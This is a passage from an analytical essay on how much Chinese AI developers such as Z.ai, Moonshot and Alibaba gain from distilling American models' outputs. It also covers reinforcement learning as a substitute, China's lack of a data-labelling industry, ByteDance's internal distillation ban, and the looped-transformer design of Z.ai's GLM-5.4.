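This finding is evidence of the threat, as Anthropic says, but it also makes the total number of exchanges a poorer measure of how much each company gained. If a modest number of exchanges brings most of the gain, Alibaba's 151 million may not have helped it many times more than Z.ai's 3.4 million helped Z.ai.

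Other developers use more data. Nathan Lambert wrote in the newsletter Interconnects in February that Olmo 3's fine-tuning set held 20 billion tokens and that ten times as much would be very reasonable. He thought the exchanges Anthropic had attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he would not call distillation a crucial factor in what Chinese developers had achieved.

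One reason for this caution is that more answers, or answers from a better model, do not reliably produce a better student. In many cases, researchers have found that a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. In *How distillation is used today*, written later in 2026, Lambert writes that the teams behind Olmo and OpenThoughts, an open collection of reasoning data, had great trouble updating their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers. A smaller, less obvious model is often the better teacher. If this also holds for Z.ai, losing access to Fable may have hurt it less than one would expect from Fable's test scores.

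Lambert also thinks Fable 5 came out too late for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 to have been trained on its outputs. This casts doubt on the White House's allegation about K3, though he bases his view on release dates, not on Moonshot's data. Fable could still have helped train later models such as GLM-5.5.

### What reinforcement learning can replace

Lambert expects distillation to matter less over time because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. Most of the computing power in reinforcement learning goes to generating the student model's own attempts, which another model's saved answers cannot replace. OpenAI's comparison of student models fits this view, since even a light round of reinforcement learning helped them more than the full reasoning traces did.

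Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, makes the argument more forcefully in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). Zyphra distils other models, and Millidge values their answers mainly as a "cold start", examples that get a student model to the point where it sometimes succeeds. After that, the hard problems are building varied tasks, checking the results reliably and stopping the model from cheating, and developers have to solve these themselves. DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 without example solutions, using only reinforcement learning on a pretrained model. This worked, though it was less efficient and the model behaved somewhat oddly.

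Even without reinforcement learning, a developer can let its model try each problem many times, fine-tune it on the correct solutions and repeat. The computing time needed depends on how often the model succeeds at the start. The next table gives the expected time for 1,000 chips to produce one correct solution to each of 10,000 problems if each chip generates 1,000 tokens a second. The success rates and the lengths of the attempts are invented.

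| Kind of problem | Starting point | Success rate | Tokens per attempt | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | No teacher | 1% | 20,000 | 6 hours |
| Short | Fine-tuned on a teacher's examples | 20% | 20,000 | 17 minutes |
| Long, agentic | No teacher | 0.1% | 1 million | 116 days |
| Long, agentic | Fine-tuned on a teacher's examples | 20% | 1 million | 14 hours |

A teacher model's help is merely convenient for short problems but could save months on long agentic ones, although a sensible developer without a teacher would start with easier tasks and work up. Lambert makes a similar exception for subjects that are new to a model, such as the research physics in the CritPt benchmark, where American models were far ahead. A few good answers from a frontier model could help a student model start learning such subjects. Chinese developers probably depend on American outputs most, if at all,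 for this new and difficult work, which a flagship model has to do well.

Z.ai has developed its own system for reinforcement learning. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report by Z.ai and Tsinghua University, describes an asynchronous design that separates generating attempts from training on them. In a simpler system, chips sit idle until the slowest attempt in a batch is finished, which wastes a lot of time when one agentic task takes minutes and another takes hours. Z.ai's system can keep training in the meantime. But some attempts then come from a slightly outdated version of the model, and Millidge counts correcting for this among the serious difficulties of reinforcement learning. Z.ai reports a drastic gain in efficiency. Access to Claude would not have given Z.ai such a system, though an engineer could ask Claude for help writing one.

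Developers may no longer be able to train a model that is fully independent of other models' outputs. Microsoft says it developed a recent model's reasoning from scratch, but Millidge doubts that it removed all reasoning traces from other models from its training data, because the internet is full of them. Chinese developers' web data must also contain American models' outputs, and blocking their accounts does not stop them from collecting those outputs.

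### Human experts and the missing data industry

American developers pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have mathematicians, doctors and programmers solve problems and write down their reasoning. Millidge regards this as distillation from human experts, and thinks Chinese developers distil from American models instead mainly because doing so is much cheaper.

China has no comparable data industry. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, written after a visit to most of the leading Chinese developers, describes one team that tried local data vendors and gave up because the quality was poor. The Center for a New American Security sees this gap as a sign that Chinese developers depend on distillation. Interconnected also notes the gap but expects ending distillation to be only a "temporary setback", because selling data takes little capital and new companies would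 meet the demand.

Both can be right, because Z.ai may have had no good replacement for Claude's reasoning in the autumn of 2026 and still be able to buy one a year later. Millidge points out that China has plenty of experts who could do the work. But training and checking them takes time, and a developer that starts hiring only after a block will lose most of that time.

Interconnected also predicted that a block would hurt independent developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot more than Alibaba or Xiaomi, which can use data from their other businesses. Anthropic later attributed by far the most exchanges to Alibaba, which is some evidence against this argument. But Alibaba may have distilled so much because it could afford to, rather than because it lacked data.

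The closest thing to a comparison case is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, whose founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers in 2023 from distilling competitors' models, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. The ban covers open models, and the company enforces it partly by detecting API use, according to insiders cited in 华尔街见闻's *大模型竞争白热化，张一鸣喊话*. At an internal meeting in the summer of 2026, Zhang argued that distillation gets in the way of long-term breakthroughs and that ByteDance should accept some short-term losses. Hess (2026), in *ByteDance founder shuns AI distillation, wary of more US scrutiny*, reports Zhang as saying that the company will not distil even if its models fall behind those of Chinese rivals.

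If the ban has held, a Chinese company can develop large models without distilling American ones. Zhang evidently thinks that this has drawbacks, and the argument inside ByteDance resumes whenever a competitor releases a strong open model. The drawbacks could be greater for Z.ai, because it doesn't have ByteDance's money or stock of video. ByteDance also has good reason to be seen to abstain after its long dispute with Washington over TikTok.

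### Other teachers and purchased transcripts

A source told Reuters that Moonshot switched to Google's and Meta's models because the two companies' latest releases were attractive substitutes, Constantin reports. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Moonshot evidently does not need OpenAI's or Anthropic's models specifically. But it turned to two other American companies when it could have used a Chinese model as the teacher, so it apparently still gets something from American outputs that is hard to find in China. In the formula, the switch reduces $r$ and leaves $s$ unchanged. Moonshot would have more difficulty if Google and Meta also tightened their safeguards.

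Purchased transcripts are another substitute, and they are valuable partly for their prompts. Lambert writes that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning set. Transcripts from a proxy service contain thousands of real requests from programmers, which a developer can reuse with any teacher model, including its own. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi launched and then extended a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model partly to collect such requests from developers around the world. Most of Xiaomi's alleged distillation of Claude began as the trial was ending.

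A developer could also distil a strong Chinese model instead of an American one. For example, DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, which are also Chinese. If the teacher is an open model, the developer can run it on its own chips and see the full reasoning and the probability of every token, which OpenAI and Anthropic try to hide. The Center for a New American Security objects that this can spread American capabilities indirectly, because one Chinese developer distils Claude and others then distil that developer's model. That may be true of past models, but it also means that Chinese developers as a group need much less access to American models than their total number of exchanges with those models suggests.

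Chinese developers get more from the United States than model outputs. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish homegrown capabilities from those derived from America. They count distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and returning researchers among the American sources. They single out distillation because its effect is plausibly significant and it is relatively fixable. A developer that replaced Claude's answers with training environments bought from an American company would still depend on American work, though no longer on American outputs.

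### GLM-5.4's design

GLM-5.4, the 750-billion-parameter model that Z.ai released on November 23, is a test of how much a Chinese developer can improve a model by changing its design.

A language model normally passes each token through each of its layers once. GLM-5.4 is a "loop transformer", which runs some of its layers twice. According to *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026), the first 26 layers run once, the next 28 run twice with the same parameters, and the last 24 run once. The model therefore performs 106 layer passes per token with 78 layers, about 36% more than if each layer ran once. The extra computation requires no memory for additional parameters, and it should help most with long reasoning and large programming projects and least with recalling facts.

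Looped models trained from scratch have tended to do worse than ordinary ones with the same training budget. Z.ai instead took the base model of GLM-5, which it had already trained, and converted it through further training. At first the second pass simply overwrote the results of the first, and the numbers inside the model grew until later layers received inputs unlike any they had seen in training. Z.ai added a gate that controls how much each pass may change. In simplified form, if $h$ is the model's internal description of a token and $F(h)$ is the result of running the looped layers on it, the gate $g$ gives

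$$h_{\text{new}} = h + g\,(F(h) - h)$$

With $g = 1$ the pass replaces the old description, and with $g = 0.2$ it moves only a fifth of the way toward the new one. After training, the first pass made partial changes and the second made its full change. Z.ai also avoided doubling the memory the model uses for earlier tokens by having the second pass reuse entries from the first and add only a window of 128 tokens, compared with the million tokens the model can handle.

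Z.ai tested the idea by training a 30-billion-parameter model with and without the loop. The looped version used about 10% more total training compute.

| Test | Without loop | With loop |
|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 19.17 | 30.42 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 47.58 | 56.26 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 40.33 | 47.67 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 71.65 | 75.05 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 50.20 | 53.47 |

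If both versions in this comparison trained on the same kind of data, a teacher model's answers cannot explain the difference between them, so the gain must come from the loop or the extra compute. Z.ai did not get the basic idea of looping by questioning Claude, either, since researchers proposed repeating layers with shared parameters in 2018. Willison (2026) points out in *GLM-5.4* that Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released its own looped model three days before GLM-5.4.

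Z.ai has given much less evidence for its claim that GLM-5.4 performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. It published no benchmark scores for GLM-5.4 itself. It says only that the model beat GLM-5.3 in 51.1% of comparisons and lost 23.1%, without describing the tasks or how the results were judged. A loop that helps a model with 30 billion parameters might help much less in one 25 times as large.

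The few independent tests of GLM-5.4 are unfavourable. In a favourite informal test, Willison asked GLM-5.4 and GLM-5.3 to draw a pelican on a bicycle in code, and found the drawings similar in quality. In early coding tests that Maier cites, GLM-5.4 at its highest effort setting took about four times as long to finish as a competing model, and Z.ai admits that GLM-5.4 tends to spend too long reasoning. These tests don't show whether it can match a model four times its size. Z.ai plans to release the weights after what it calls safety hardening, and other researchers could then run the full benchmarks and measure what the second pass adds.
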